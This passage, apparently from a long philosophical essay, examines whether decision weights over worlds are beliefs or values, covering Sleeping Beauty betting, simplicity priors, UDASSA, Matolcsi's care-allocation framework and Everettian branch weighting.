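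An observer could instead ask people for their probabilities. The decision theorist Robert Nau took roughly this view, treating "true probability" as a basic notion that only people's own reports can reveal. Another option, like Carlsmith's comparison with an urn, is to offer a bet whose prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* discusses several such prizes. Money fails for a bet on hyperinflation, because ten dollars would then buy very little. Matolcsi prefers to imagine a happy planet appearing far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. If someone is indifferent between having the planet appear if hyperinflation happens and having it appear with a 10 per cent chance, their probability of hyperinflation is 10 per cent. Even this prize fails for some questions. For a bet on whether we live in a simulation, it matters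 whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation, and for a bet on the number of alien civilisations, one more planet may be worth less if the universe is already full of life.

### Sleeping Beauty

Matolcsi also uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which the odds an agent should accept differ from the weight of the world it is betting on. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads.

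Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and let q be the price at which she is indifferent. Seen from before the experiment, each world has a weight of 1/2. In the heads world she gains 1 − q once, and in the tails world she loses q twice. She is indifferent when

½·(1 − q) − ½·2q = 0, 

which gives q = 1/3. The heads world still has a weight of 1/2. The odds are lower because she places the bet twice in the tails world, which doubles what is at stake there.

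If the prize is chocolate instead of money, Beauty chooses at each waking between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a random number generator, which draws a new number each time, gives a number below p. If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much as one, the heads option is worth ½ and the generator option is worth ½·p + ½·2p, so she is again indifferent at p = 1/3.

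But she may think that eating the same chocolate again, with no memory of the first time, adds nothing. Then all that matters is whether she eats any. The heads option still gives her a chance of 1/2. With the generator, her chance is p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, because she gets two tries. She is indifferent when

½·p + ½·[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½, 

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0 and gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, the answer is about 0.354. And if the generator draws only one number and uses it at both wakings, someone who gives no value to repeats is indifferent at exactly 1/2. Beauty's opinion of the coin is the same in all these cases.

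Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how the odds Beauty accepts depend on how she values her copies, the different versions of her that wake up. At each waking, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the welfare of all the copies, her expected gain at a price of £x is ½·2(1 − x) − ½·x, so she pays up to £2/3. If she averages the welfare of the copies in each world, her expected gain is ½·(1 − x) − ½·x, so she pays only up to £1/2.

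Selfish agents divide in the same way. Armstrong imagines a version in which heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chance, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, she has nothing at stake when the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists. The coupon is then worth −¼·x + ½·(1 − x) to her, so she pays up to £2/3. If she instead identifies with whoever has her psychology, she counts Snow White's loss in that case as her own and pays only up to £1/2.

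| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the tails coupon | Implied odds on heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare of the copies | £0.67 | 1/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | £0.50 | 1/2 |
| Only the person with her body | £0.67 | 1/3 |
| The person with her psychology | £0.50 | 1/2 |

If she also averages over other people, the price depends on how many there are. With N others, it is (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N), which rises from £0.50 with nobody else to about £0.65 with ten others, and approaches £0.67 as N grows. One would expect this dependence in someone who values an average, whereas few people would want their opinion of a coin to depend on the size of the population.

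Armstrong's derivations assume that copies can keep to a plan made in advance and that identical copies choose alike. Without those assumptions, it is even harder to tell from an agent's choices what she believes. A causal decision theorist who gives heads a probability of 1/3 generally makes the same choices as an evidential decision theorist who gives it 1/2, because the evidential theorist treats her decision as settling both purchases in the tails world. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. One could also draw the more modest conclusion that the coin's probability is 1/2 when the experiment begins, and that the terms of a bet have to specify who collects the winnings and how often.

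### Error or difference of taste

Suppose one agent weights EVEN at 0.5 and refuses in the digit problem, while another weights it at 0.39 and pays. If the weights are beliefs, the agent that refuses may have made a mistake by overlooking Benford's law. If they express how much each agent cares about a world, neither agent needs to be wrong. Teaching the first agent Benford's law would help show which they are. If its weight on EVEN then dropped to 0.39, that would suggest the weight was a belief. If it understood the law and still kept the weight at 0.5, it would be easier to understand as caring about the EVEN world more than the frequencies suggest.

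Many people dislike the idea that differences in weights are a matter of taste. Matolcsi wouldn't shrug off someone's claim of a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, as one might shrug off a preference for vanilla over chocolate. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether only taste would then separate a creationist from an atheist. Dai replied that the initial weights would have to come from moral philosophy, but that the right decisions would follow from them in a lawful way. An agent could still miscalculate what its weights imply.

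The commenter then asked why, if there is no fact about which world is real, we shouldn't choose weights that favour worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't actually care only about such worlds, and asked whether a proof that all worlds are real would make the commenter spend all their money on lottery tickets. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that most people's cares already resemble ordinary beliefs. But this is no argument against somebody who does care only about the worlds where their ticket wins. On the care reading, that person makes no mistake in buying the tickets, which is a serious drawback of that reading.

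The commenter also cited their memory that wishing for things had never made them happen. That is good evidence that wishing won't work for someone who already gives most weight to worlds where the future resembles the past, but someone who gives more weight to worlds where wishes start to work tomorrow would expect the same memories.

### How evidence bears on a care

If a weight measures how much an agent cares about a world, evidence need not change it, but an agent whose weights stay fixed can still learn. Suppose an agent cares equally about worlds of type A and type B and will see either a red or a green light. It divides its care as follows.

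| | Red light | Green light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Type B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The agent's response to a red light usually affects only the worlds with a red light, and among those, type A has four times the weight of type B. The agent therefore acts like an updating agent that now believes with probability 0.8 that it is in a world of type A. Dai describes ordinary updating as an approximation to this kind of choice that works in most situations.

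The drawback is that the light's reliability also comes to depend on what the agent cares about. "Red is a good sign of A" now means only that the agent cares more about A worlds with red lights than about A worlds with green ones. If two scientists disagree about how reliable an instrument is, it seems more natural to say that one of them is wrong about it.

The care reading is more helpful to an updateless agent facing Omega, because the agent no longer has to justify choosing by a belief it has given up. Learning that the coin fell tails doesn't by itself make anyone stop caring about the heads world. But an agent that never cared about the heads world, or that stops caring as soon as it sees tails, can use the same defence for refusing to pay. The care reading therefore makes paying reasonable for agents with certain values but gives no grounds for criticizing agents without them.

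### Preferences about other worlds

An agent's utility in one world usually depends only on what happens in that world. Some people who discuss updateless agents call preferences "nosy" when they also concern events in other worlds. An agent with nosy preferences can pay Omega even if it updates completely. After tails, it gives the heads world a weight of zero, but its utility in the tails world still depends partly on what would have happened in the heads world. At Nesov's stakes, it pays if it values a dollar in the heads world at more than a cent in the tails world, the same threshold as for an agent that keeps a reduced weight on heads.

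Nosy preferences cause more trouble when an agent is unsure what to value. Suppose there are two equally weighted worlds. In one, eating meat is wrong and a meat dinner is worth −10. In the other, it is harmless and the dinner is worth +6. The agent will find out which world it is in before it cooks. With ordinary preferences, the best policy is to cook meat only in the harmless world, which is worth 0.5·6 = 3. But the values that are correct in the first world might also object to meat in the second. If they direct a share n of their concern there, cooking meat in the harmless world is worth

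0.5·6 − 0.5·n·10 = 3 − 5n, 

and an updateless agent avoids it once n is above 0.6. It then gives up a harmless dinner to satisfy values that it knows are mistaken in the world it is in. An updating agent would drop those values on learning that meat is harmless.

One participant in an online discussion suggested that nosiness balances itself, much like probability, because concern for another world leaves less for one's own. In the example, only a share 1 − n of the vegetarian values' concern remains for the world where they are correct. Another participant thought that nosy preferences were irrational and not worth modelling. Someone who has learned that cows feel nothing may still hesitate to eat them, but usually because the information could be wrong, which ordinary uncertainty already covers. A third thought it reasonable to care about other worlds in some cases. If the inhabitants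 of another mathematical universe had come to see torture as good, a person could reasonably hope that some accident there would reverse their goals. The same participant still advised against giving an updateless agent a prior full of such values, since each of them would then influence what happens in this world.

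## Weighting infinitely many worlds by simplicity

The digit problem has two worlds, so an agent can give them equal weight, whether or not it should. Someone who thinks that every possible world is real, or that every possible hypothesis deserves some weight, has infinitely many worlds to consider and can't give them all equal weight.

### Why the weights can't all be equal

If worlds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end all have the same weight w, the first N worlds have a total weight of N·w. If w is positive, this total grows without limit as N grows. For example, if each world has a weight of one billionth, the first billion worlds have a total weight of 1, and infinitely many worlds remain. If w is zero, the total is zero. Equal weights therefore never have a total that is both finite and positive.

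Only ratios between weights affect choice, but an infinite total can still cause a problem when a choice matters in infinitely many worlds. If it matters in only finitely many, the others drop out of the comparison between policies. Suppose every world has weight 1, and carrying an umbrella gains 1 in every odd-numbered world and loses 1 in every even-numbered one. If the agent adds these up in order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If it instead adds two odd worlds for every even one, the total grows without limit, although every world is still counted exactly once. When the weights have a finite total and the utilities stay within fixed limits, the sum is the same in any order.

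Even if the weights have a finite total, the weighted sum of utilities can depend on the order of addition when utilities can grow without limit. For example, suppose world n has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so that the weights add up to 1, and a policy gains 2ⁿ/n in odd-numbered worlds and loses 2ⁿ/n in even-numbered ones. The weighted values are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 1.04 if the agent adds two gains before each loss. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, discuss such cases and propose evaluating an option by the conclusions that hold under every admissible way of adding up its values.

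Finitely additive measures are an exception to the proof. They can give each world a weight of zero and the whole collection a weight of 1, because they require weights to add up only across finitely many groups of worlds. But an agent that uses one can't evaluate a deal between two particular worlds, since the ratio of zero to zero is undefined. The weight it gives a group can also depend on the order in which the worlds are listed. If the even-numbered worlds get a weight of a half in the usual order, the same method gives them a third when two odd worlds are listed before each even one. The agent may also be indifferent to a policy that is better in every world. If the policy gains 1 in the first world, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, all but finitely many of the gains are smaller than any given positive amount, so the overall weighted gain is zero.

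The essay *PSA* suggests doing without a measure and instead adding up everything that matters across all the worlds. It draws on Toby Ord's work with hyperreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. It concedes that the answer would depend on the order of addition, and suggests that the only principled order might come from a universal computer, which could bring back a preference for simple worlds.

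### Worlds as programs

An agent that keeps to ordinary weights has to weight some worlds more than others, and the most common proposal is to favour simple ones. Simplicity weighting treats each world's whole history as the output of a computer program. The program runs on a universal machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. A world whose program is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit world gets 1/1,024 and a 13-bit world gets 1/8,192, so the first counts 8 times as much. The agent should then accept a loss of $100 in the 10-bit world only for a gain of more than $800 in the 13-bit world.

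If every string of bits were a program, the weights would have an infinite total, because the 2ⁿ programs of each length n would add 2ⁿ·2⁻ⁿ = 1 to it. The usual remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, whose ends can be found without a separate marker. No such program can be the beginning of another. If an endless tape is filled with bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance that it starts with a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, which is also the program's weight. The tape can't start with two different programs, so the weights add up to at most 1. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, the total would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

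Solomonoff induction predicts by starting with these weights and discarding programs that don't fit what the agent has observed. *Probabilities are not the right concept* illustrates it with a law of nature under which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Before that date, this law fits the evidence as well as the usual one. But its program must include the exception, and if that takes 20 extra bits, the law gets about a millionth of the usual law's weight. No computer can carry out the full procedure, so even its supporters treat it as an ideal to approximate.

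### How much the choice of machine matters

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose machine U can imitate machine V with the help of an interpreter c bits long. Any n-bit program for V then runs on U as a program of c + n bits. If V can imitate U with an interpreter of d bits, every world's weights on the two machines satisfy

2⁻ᶜ·w_V ≤ w_U ≤ 2ᵈ·w_V. 

The numbers c and d are the same for every world, so changing the machine changes any world's weight by a bounded factor. The ratio between two worlds' weights can change by a factor of up to 2^(c + d), which is about a million even if each interpreter is only 10 bits long.

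Enough evidence can outweigh such a factor. If one program predicts every observation with certainty and its rival gives each a probability of one half, 20 observations cancel a millionfold advantage for the rival. But people often have to act before they have enough evidence. Matolcsi gives the example of Bigfoot in the next room. On a machine whose programming language has Bigfoot built in, a program for the usual laws of physics plus Bigfoot is very short. Knowing that this machine's predictions will eventually match those of other machines doesn't help someone who relies on it and has to decide now whether to open the door.

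Evidence helps even less with deals across worlds, because an updateless agent keeps its prior weights whatever it observes. A disagreement about the machine can therefore persist. Even at Nesov's generous stakes, the agent should refuse the deal if the losing world has more than 100 times the weight of the winning one. If the two worlds start with equal weight, a shift of 7 bits toward the losing world is enough to cross that threshold, since it makes that world 2⁷, or 128, times as heavy as the other.

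The assumption that every world is a program is also questionable. Matolcsi borrows a case from Wei Dai in which trustworthy aliens claim to have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. An agent that considers only computable worlds gives the claim zero weight no matter what evidence the aliens show it, which seems too confident.

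### Preferences without existence

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2014 that simplicity weights measure how much an agent cares about each world. On this view, which he calls preferences without existence, no mathematically possible universe is more real than any other. He presents it as a conversation about creatures that evolve in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes under fixed rules. One speaker hopes the creatures will avoid destroying themselves, and still hopes so after hearing that nobody will run the simulation any further. After learning that the automaton's rules take millions of bits to describe, the speaker still hopes the creatures survive, but much less strongly.

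Garrabrant argues that a simplicity weight leads to the same decisions whether it measures a world's existence or how much the agent cares about it, because it multiplies the same utility either way. He also prepares for simple observations because his actions matter more to him in the worlds where he makes those observations, and he asks how this differs from expecting them.

One difference is that an expectation can explain something. A commenter on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) argued that if all experiences are equally real, most of them should be disorderly, so we should be surprised that ours are orderly. Garrabrant thinks this argument presupposes a measure by which most experiences are disorderly. His position is consistent, but it means he can't count the orderliness of our world as evidence for it.

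Other critics accused him of "physics racism" for caring less about people whose universe has complicated laws. His weights make a universe about a million times as important if its description is 20 bits shorter. He answered that he is comparing infinite collections of universes, and that no fact settles which is larger. One can match each member of the first with a million members of the second, or the other way round. If every endless tape counts equally, a universe with a short program gets more weight because the program leaves most of the tape free, so more tapes produce that universe. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but counting every tape equally gives different weights on different machines. He still has to choose a machine, and on his view that choice is a matter of values.

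Kokotajlod, another commenter on Benya's essay, objected that the same move could rescue any theory. Suppose someone believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, some copies of that person live in solar systems with such a teapot, and the believer can say those copies matter most. Garrabrant agreed that there is no objective difference between this and his own proposal. He compared it to his view of morality, on which killing really is bad from his point of view, though no outside principle makes it so. Kokotajlod then imagined two groups that use different simplicity weights and so prepare for different results from a physics experiment. Afterward, the group that prepared for the wrong result can say that they turned out to be in a more complicated world, and that they never predicted otherwise. The experiment therefore need not count against either group,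 which is a flaw in a theory of evidence.

### How strong can a preference for simplicity be?

Benya agrees with Garrabrant that a multiverse without a measure is the most reasonable hypothesis, but isn't certain. If some worlds exist more than others, acting as if they don't could be a serious mistake. Benya therefore considers acting as if degree of existence matters until something blatantly disorderly happens, such as a voice from nowhere telling everyone on Earth that the multiverse has no measure. After that, one would act on Garrabrant's view.

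The plan tests how much someone cares about simplicity. If Garrabrant's view is correct, there are worlds with the voice and worlds without it, and the plan is best only in worlds with it. If describing the voice takes 100 extra bits, simplicity weighting gives a world with the voice about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of the same world without it, so following the plan gives up nearly everything of value. Yet the plan seems sensible to Benya, who thinks a world with one strange event matters nearly as much as a world with none. Garrabrant replied that he had the same reaction at first, but on reflection he might care about simplicity that much.

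Benya's example makes exact simplicity weights hard to accept as a description of what people care about, since few people would think a miracle makes its witnesses almost worthless. The example is less of a problem if the weights are beliefs, because someone who thinks a miracle has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can still care about its witnesses as much as about anyone else.

Dai, commenting on the essay, was wary of saying that people do or should care more about simple worlds. He thought the original case for Solomonoff's weights was that they are never too far from the right weights, whatever those are, as long as a program can compute the right ones. Similarly, a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so its pattern of care can't be too far from simplicity weighting either. An agent with simplicity weights might therefore seem reasonable to us while having the wrong values. But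 this limit is loose. A pattern of care that takes a million bits to describe could still give a world up to about 2^1,000,000 times the weight that simplicity does.

### Caring most about worlds where one wins

If weights express care, people could also care most about the worlds where they win, and Dai's answer about lottery tickets appeals only to what people already care about. Dai's critic, commenting on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, added a version of the objection that requires infinitely many worlds. Everything already turns out as the critic would like in infinitely many of them, so the critic asked why anyone should make an effort for the sake of the worlds that are harder to improve.

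The weighted sum gives a partial answer. If the critic gets the same good result in a world whatever they do, that world doesn't affect the comparison between policies. The critic's choices therefore depend on the weights of the other worlds, where effort makes a difference. This doesn't resolve the case of the lottery ticket buyer, whose choice does matter in the worlds they care about most.

Dai also thought the critic was wrong to assume that people start out with wishful weights and need arguments to give them up. In his view, wishful thinking is a fault in how people reason from their weights. Brains evolved to reward people for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning, so people miscalculate what their own weights imply. This would explain why someone can hope to win the lottery and still not spend their savings on tickets.

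Evolution may also explain the habit of favouring simplicity. In the discussion of Benya's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggested that evolution killed off "anti-inductive" minds, which treat the fact that something has never happened as a sign that it is about to. He acknowledged that he relied on his own preference for simplicity to choose this explanation over one involving magic. The explanation still helps explain where the habit came from, but it can't justify the habit to someone who doesn't share it.

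The evolutionary explanation also explains less than Garrabrant needs. One critic pointed out that bacteria are adapted to their actual environment, not to a mixture of all possible environments. Natural selection would build in information about this world, which is more efficient than making each mind start from general simplicity weights. Another critic noted that a monkey doesn't know how many bits it takes to specify its physics, and would behave the same if it ran on different physics. An evolved taste for simple patterns in everyday life is quite different from caring less about people in universes that take longer programs to describe.

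### Weighting moments as well as worlds

Weighting worlds by simplicity can still give an infinite total if the worlds are large enough. Suppose that for every n there is a universe with an n-bit program and at least 2ⁿ inhabited planets. Each planet in that universe has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so the universe contributes at least 1 to the total. There are infinitely many such universes, so the total is infinite for an agent that cares about what happens on every planet.

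UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") deals with this by also weighting the moments within each world. If describing a universe takes *a* bits and locating a particular observer's moment in it takes *b* more, that moment gets a weight of 2^−(*a* + *b*). Solomonoff induction already does something close to this, because a program that predicts someone's observations has to pick out that person as well as the laws of physics. Matolcsi discusses the proposal in a series of essays from 2026.

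UDASSA's best-known advantage is that it seems to make Boltzmann brains negligible, even all of them together. These are working brains that form for a moment, very occasionally, from particles drifting at random after the stars have burned out. If the universe lasts forever, they outnumber ordinary brains infinitely many times over, but each gets very little weight because picking it out from so much random motion takes a huge number of bits. A commenter pointed out that once a program has located an ordinary person, it can add an instruction to find the first identical copy in the later chaos. That might take only about 20 more bits, which would give the copy about a millionth of the original's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction and thought a millionth was still small enough to ignore. The commenter added that on some machines the copy would be easier to describe than the original,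 and that further observations wouldn't correct this, since the two have the same experiences.

A second difficulty is that the strictest form of UDASSA can't easily accommodate randomness. If a physical constant has endless patternless digits, no short program produces it, so the strict version treats it as almost impossible. The remedy, which also comes up in the comments on *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is to describe probability distributions instead of single outcomes. "Pick the constant at random between 0 and 1" is a short description, even though most of the numbers it could pick have no short description of their own.

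Even with this remedy, an agent can change the weights by its own actions. A civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe becomes easy to describe, so its citizens' moments gain weight. Other civilisations then have a reason to build larger ones. People could also write a program for a paradise containing copies of themselves and print the program all over the galaxy. The program is long, but "the most common text in our universe" is a short description of it, so the paradise gains weight even if nobody runs the program. Matolcsi finds it absurd that anyone could make a world more real by printing its program.

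He also worries that an advanced civilisation could simulate enormous numbers of minds that, like ours, seem to themselves to live at a turning point in history. It could then decide what those minds see next to influence decisions elsewhere. He thinks a formal simplicity prior would give these simulations so much weight that they would dominate the prior's predictions. One commenter replied that a strange conclusion might be a reason to give up our ordinary intuitions about probability rather than the prior.

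### A tenth of a per cent for simplicity

Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, gives up on finding the correct weights. He thinks nobody could detect how real a moment is, so the weights may as well be a matter of values. He agrees with Garrabrant on this, but doesn't see why simplicity should be the only value that counts. One could instead rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, which also gives a finite total. He also thinks that people who start with a simplicity prior are cheating, because it appeals to them only after they have seen how well simple laws describe this world.

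Matolcsi calls his framework OSAC, for "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". The agent has many distributions over worlds and moments, gives each a share of its care, and adds up the results. The value it can get from each distribution is bounded. If a distribution has 2 per cent of the agent's care, the best possible result there is worth 2 per cent of the agent's total utility, and learning that space holds a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise this to 200 per cent. Matolcsi calls the bounds "very crucial", because without them any theory in which more people are affected could determine the whole decision. The bounds also let him give existing religions about a ten-thousandth of his influence without a promise of infinite reward outweighing everything else.

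He puts only about 0.1 per cent of his care on distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to what he calls "mystical" distributions, which favour worlds with features such as being dramatic, beautiful, very good or very bad. Yet he concludes that about 99 per cent of his influence on what he values comes through worlds that are roughly as physics describes them.

The step from 0.1 to 99 per cent works like the example of the red and green lights. Matolcsi's observations don't change how much he cares about each kind of world, only which of them he can affect. He sees a world that seems to run on simple laws, so he asks which of his distributions he can affect from a world like that.

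He can affect the simple worlds directly, which accounts for 0.1 per cent. To affect the most dramatic worlds, he needs a more roundabout story, such as a deity in a dramatic world that raises its heirs in simple-looking ones. But the deity could equally have chosen beautiful worlds, or any of many other kinds. He therefore gives such stories the same 0.1 per cent that he gave simplicity, and divides by four because they are contrived. The other distributions then contribute

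99.9% · 0.1% · ¼ ≈ 0.025%, 

which is 0.025/0.125, or about 20 per cent of his total influence. He lowers this to 10 per cent because he seems to live at an unusually important time, which matters more if the world is as it looks. He then lowers it to 1 per cent because he has little idea what would help a world run by an inscrutable deity. He admits that all these numbers are more or less made up.

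The 0.1 per cent itself hardly matters. Let s be the share of care for simple worlds and r the chance that a simple-looking world is the right place from which to affect the others. The mystical distributions then have a share of

(1 − s)·r/4 ÷ [s + (1 − s)·r/4]. 

Matolcsi sets r equal to s and points out that s then nearly cancels, so the answer is close to 20 per cent for any small s. But the result depends heavily on that choice of r. The table keeps s at 0.1 per cent and varies r. The last column reduces the odds by the same factor of about 25 as his two later adjustments.

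| r | Mystical share at first | After the later adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1% |
| 1% | 71% | 9% |
| 10% | 96% | 50% |

When a reader asked why the two numbers should be linked, Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to value simple physics, and that if it is odd for him, it is probably odd for a deity too. This is unconvincing because a creator could have reasons to make a simple-looking world other than valuing simplicity for its own sake. In one of Matolcsi's own examples, a voice from a burning bush explains that the world is orderly because justice requires some order. Matolcsi also cares about worlds where truth is easiest to know, and those seem likely to have simple laws. For distributions like these, r could well be 1 per cent or more. His conclusion that simple worlds should guide most of his actions still holds if r is 1 per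 cent, since they would have about 91 per cent of his influence, but it fails if r is much above 10 per cent.

Matolcsi is more worried that he could adjust the weights until he got the answer he wanted for each problem. One of his examples shows how much freedom he has to do this. Two theories, A and B, seem equally plausible, and each implies a million worlds, all of them habitable if A is true but only one if B is. A common way of counting observers makes B a million times less likely than A once we find ourselves alive. Matolcsi instead cares about three distributions of inhabited worlds: a broad one that covers both theories, one for A alone and one for B alone. He weights them 10 to 1 to 1. Nearly all the inhabited worlds in the broad distribution belong to A, so B gets about 1/12 of his influence, or 8.3 per cent, which sounds about right to him. But his only general rule here is that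 the two narrower distributions must together weigh less than the broad one. Weights of 10 to 3 to 3 would also satisfy it, and would give B about 19 per cent. If the two narrower distributions have equal weights, B's share can be anything up to about 25 per cent.

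## Weighting the branches of a quantum measurement

Matolcsi could adjust his weights freely because only his own values determined them. Quantum mechanics may provide a basis for weights that doesn't depend on the agent's values. On one interpretation, a measurement leads to several worlds that all exist, and the physics assigns a number to each. People disagree about whether an agent should use that number to weight each world.

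### One measurement, several successors

A physicist who measures an atom's spin along some axis finds either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the atom can be in a superposition of the two, in which each result has an amplitude. The Born rule gives each result a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

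In the textbook account, one result happens and the other part of the superposition vanishes. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that it never vanishes. Instead, the superposition spreads to the instrument and the physicist, so she sees up in one branch and down in another. A process called decoherence almost immediately stops the branches from affecting each other, so each is in effect a separate world. A branch's Born weight is its squared amplitude. This weight can't simply be the chance that the branch turns out to be real, because in Everett's account every branch is real.

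Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, describes a choice that depends on how much each branch counts. Before a spin measurement, someone who hates olives can sign a form. If she signs, her successor on the up branch has to eat olives and her successor on the down branch gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither eats anything. If the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, she should sign only if the up branch has a weight below 0.5. She needs this weight to decide even if she knows everything that will happen.

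Some defenders of Everett think the woman is uncertain after all. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, suggests treating a person as a whole history stretching into the future, in which case nobody knows before a measurement which history is theirs. Greaves replies that the woman knows she will see up and knows she will see down, so there is no further fact for her to be unsure of. She should care about both successors for the same reasons people ordinarily care about their one future self. She needs a caring measure, a number for how much she cares about each branch, and Greaves proposes that it should equal the Born weight.

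The measure would also help explain how experiments can test Everett's theory. Without some weighting, the theory implies little more than that every possible run of results occurs on some branch, so no run could count against it. Greaves conjectures that an agent who cares about branches in proportion to their Born weights can treat experiments as evidence in the usual way, because she makes the same bets as someone who treats those weights as probabilities.

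### Counting branches

The obvious rival is egalitarianism. All the successors are equally real, so perhaps an agent should care about them equally. If each result has one branch, up and down each get a weight of 1/2, whatever their amplitudes.

Counting every sequence of results equally fits badly with experiments. Suppose the Born weight of up is 0.9 and a physicist makes 100 measurements. About 96 per cent of the 2^100 possible sequences contain between 40 and 60 ups, so someone who counted them equally would expect a result in that range, but experimenters find about 90 ups. The sequences with 60 or fewer ups have a total Born weight below 10⁻¹⁴.

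Equal counting also lets irrelevant events change a branch's weight. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) gives an example in which Alice's device measures a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down, but she doesn't look at the result. If it was up, Bob's device then measures a second particle, which splits the up branch in two. The down branch is now one of three branches instead of one of two, so its weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nothing has happened to Alice, her particle or her device.

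Suppose that before Bob's measurement someone offers Alice a deal that costs her $10 if her result was up and pays her $15 if it was down. With equal weights, the deal is worth 0.5·15 − 0.5·10 = $2.50, so she would pay $2 to take it. After Bob's measurement, it is worth (1/3)·15 − (2/3)·10 = −$1.67, so she would pay $1.50 to cancel it, leaving each of her successors $3.50 poorer.

An egalitarian can avoid this loss by looking ahead. If Alice knows that Bob's measurement is coming, she can give down a weight of 1/3 from the start and refuse the deal. Sebens and Carroll don't think the switch alone refutes equal counting, since similar switches are common when people reason about ordinary duplicates. But looking ahead requires a final count of branches, and branching never stops. In the unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) points out that the agent would have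 to work out how much branching each option causes over the whole lifetime of the universe. He warns readers not to assume he still endorses the paper.

Saunders argues that equal counting is an inconsistent rule for probabilities. Just after the first measurement, up has a probability of 1/2. Every up branch stays an up branch and no down branch becomes one, so the probability of up after Bob's measurement should be 1·½ + 0·½ = ½, but equal counting gives 2/3. A different counting rule avoids the contradiction by dividing each branch's weight equally among the branches it splits into. The table compares the weights each rule gives to down.

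| Rule | Equal amplitudes, one split | After the up branch splits again | One split, Born weights 2/3 up and 1/3 down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count all current branches equally | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Divide equally at each split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Use Born weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Dividing the weight equally among the branches at each split is coherent, and Saunders finds it, if anything, more intuitive than simple counting. But it also conflicts with the frequencies that experimenters observe, and he cites a 2019 result by McQueen and Vaidman that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

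Both rules assume that branches can be counted, which is true only in simplified examples. Decoherence picks out branches only approximately, and how finely to divide the quantum state is partly a matter of choice. A slightly different division can drastically change how many branches have a given result while hardly affecting their total Born weight. Many of the interactions that cause branching also depend on position, which varies continuously. Greaves concludes that egalitarianism is incoherent. Wallace has said that the number of branches can't be defined even approximately, which would rule out basing decisions on a rough count.

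Saunders argues that branch counting would fail even if physics one day supplied a finest division into branches. If one counts every possible branch, including those with an amplitude of zero, the count doesn't depend on the state. If one leaves those out, raising an amplitude slightly above zero can change the count enormously. He does allow one kind of counting, in which the state is divided into branches of equal Born weight. If each branch has weight 1/300, a result with weight 2/3 has 200 branches and one with weight 1/3 has 100. A finer division would change these numbers but not their ratio. The counts match the Born rule only because Born weights were used to define what counts as one branch.

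### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

The failure of counting doesn't establish that Born weights are right. In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent who accepts Everett's theory must use them, and the philosopher David Wallace later made his assumptions explicit. As Greaves sets it out, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent's preferences between bets obey the usual axioms of decision theory, with branches in place of possible states. For example, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
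2. The agent is indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical situation. Greaves calls this "physicality".
3. The agent is indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same initial state for the same rewards, however the instrument makes the measurement. Wallace calls this "measurement neutrality".

The argument begins with two results of equal amplitude. In an unpublished paper, Wallace explains this step using a particle that decays on one branch and not on the other. Bet A pays $1,000 if it decays, and bet B pays $1,000 if it doesn't. A moment later, a machine erases every trace of whether the particle decayed and which bet the agent chose. Either bet then leaves one successor with the money and one without, and since nobody could have spent the money before the erasure, the agent has no reason to prefer one bet to the other. The two branches therefore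 count equally. In quantum mechanics, this argument works only if the Born weights are equal. Otherwise, bet A might leave the money on the heavier branch and bet B on the lighter one, and the final states would differ.

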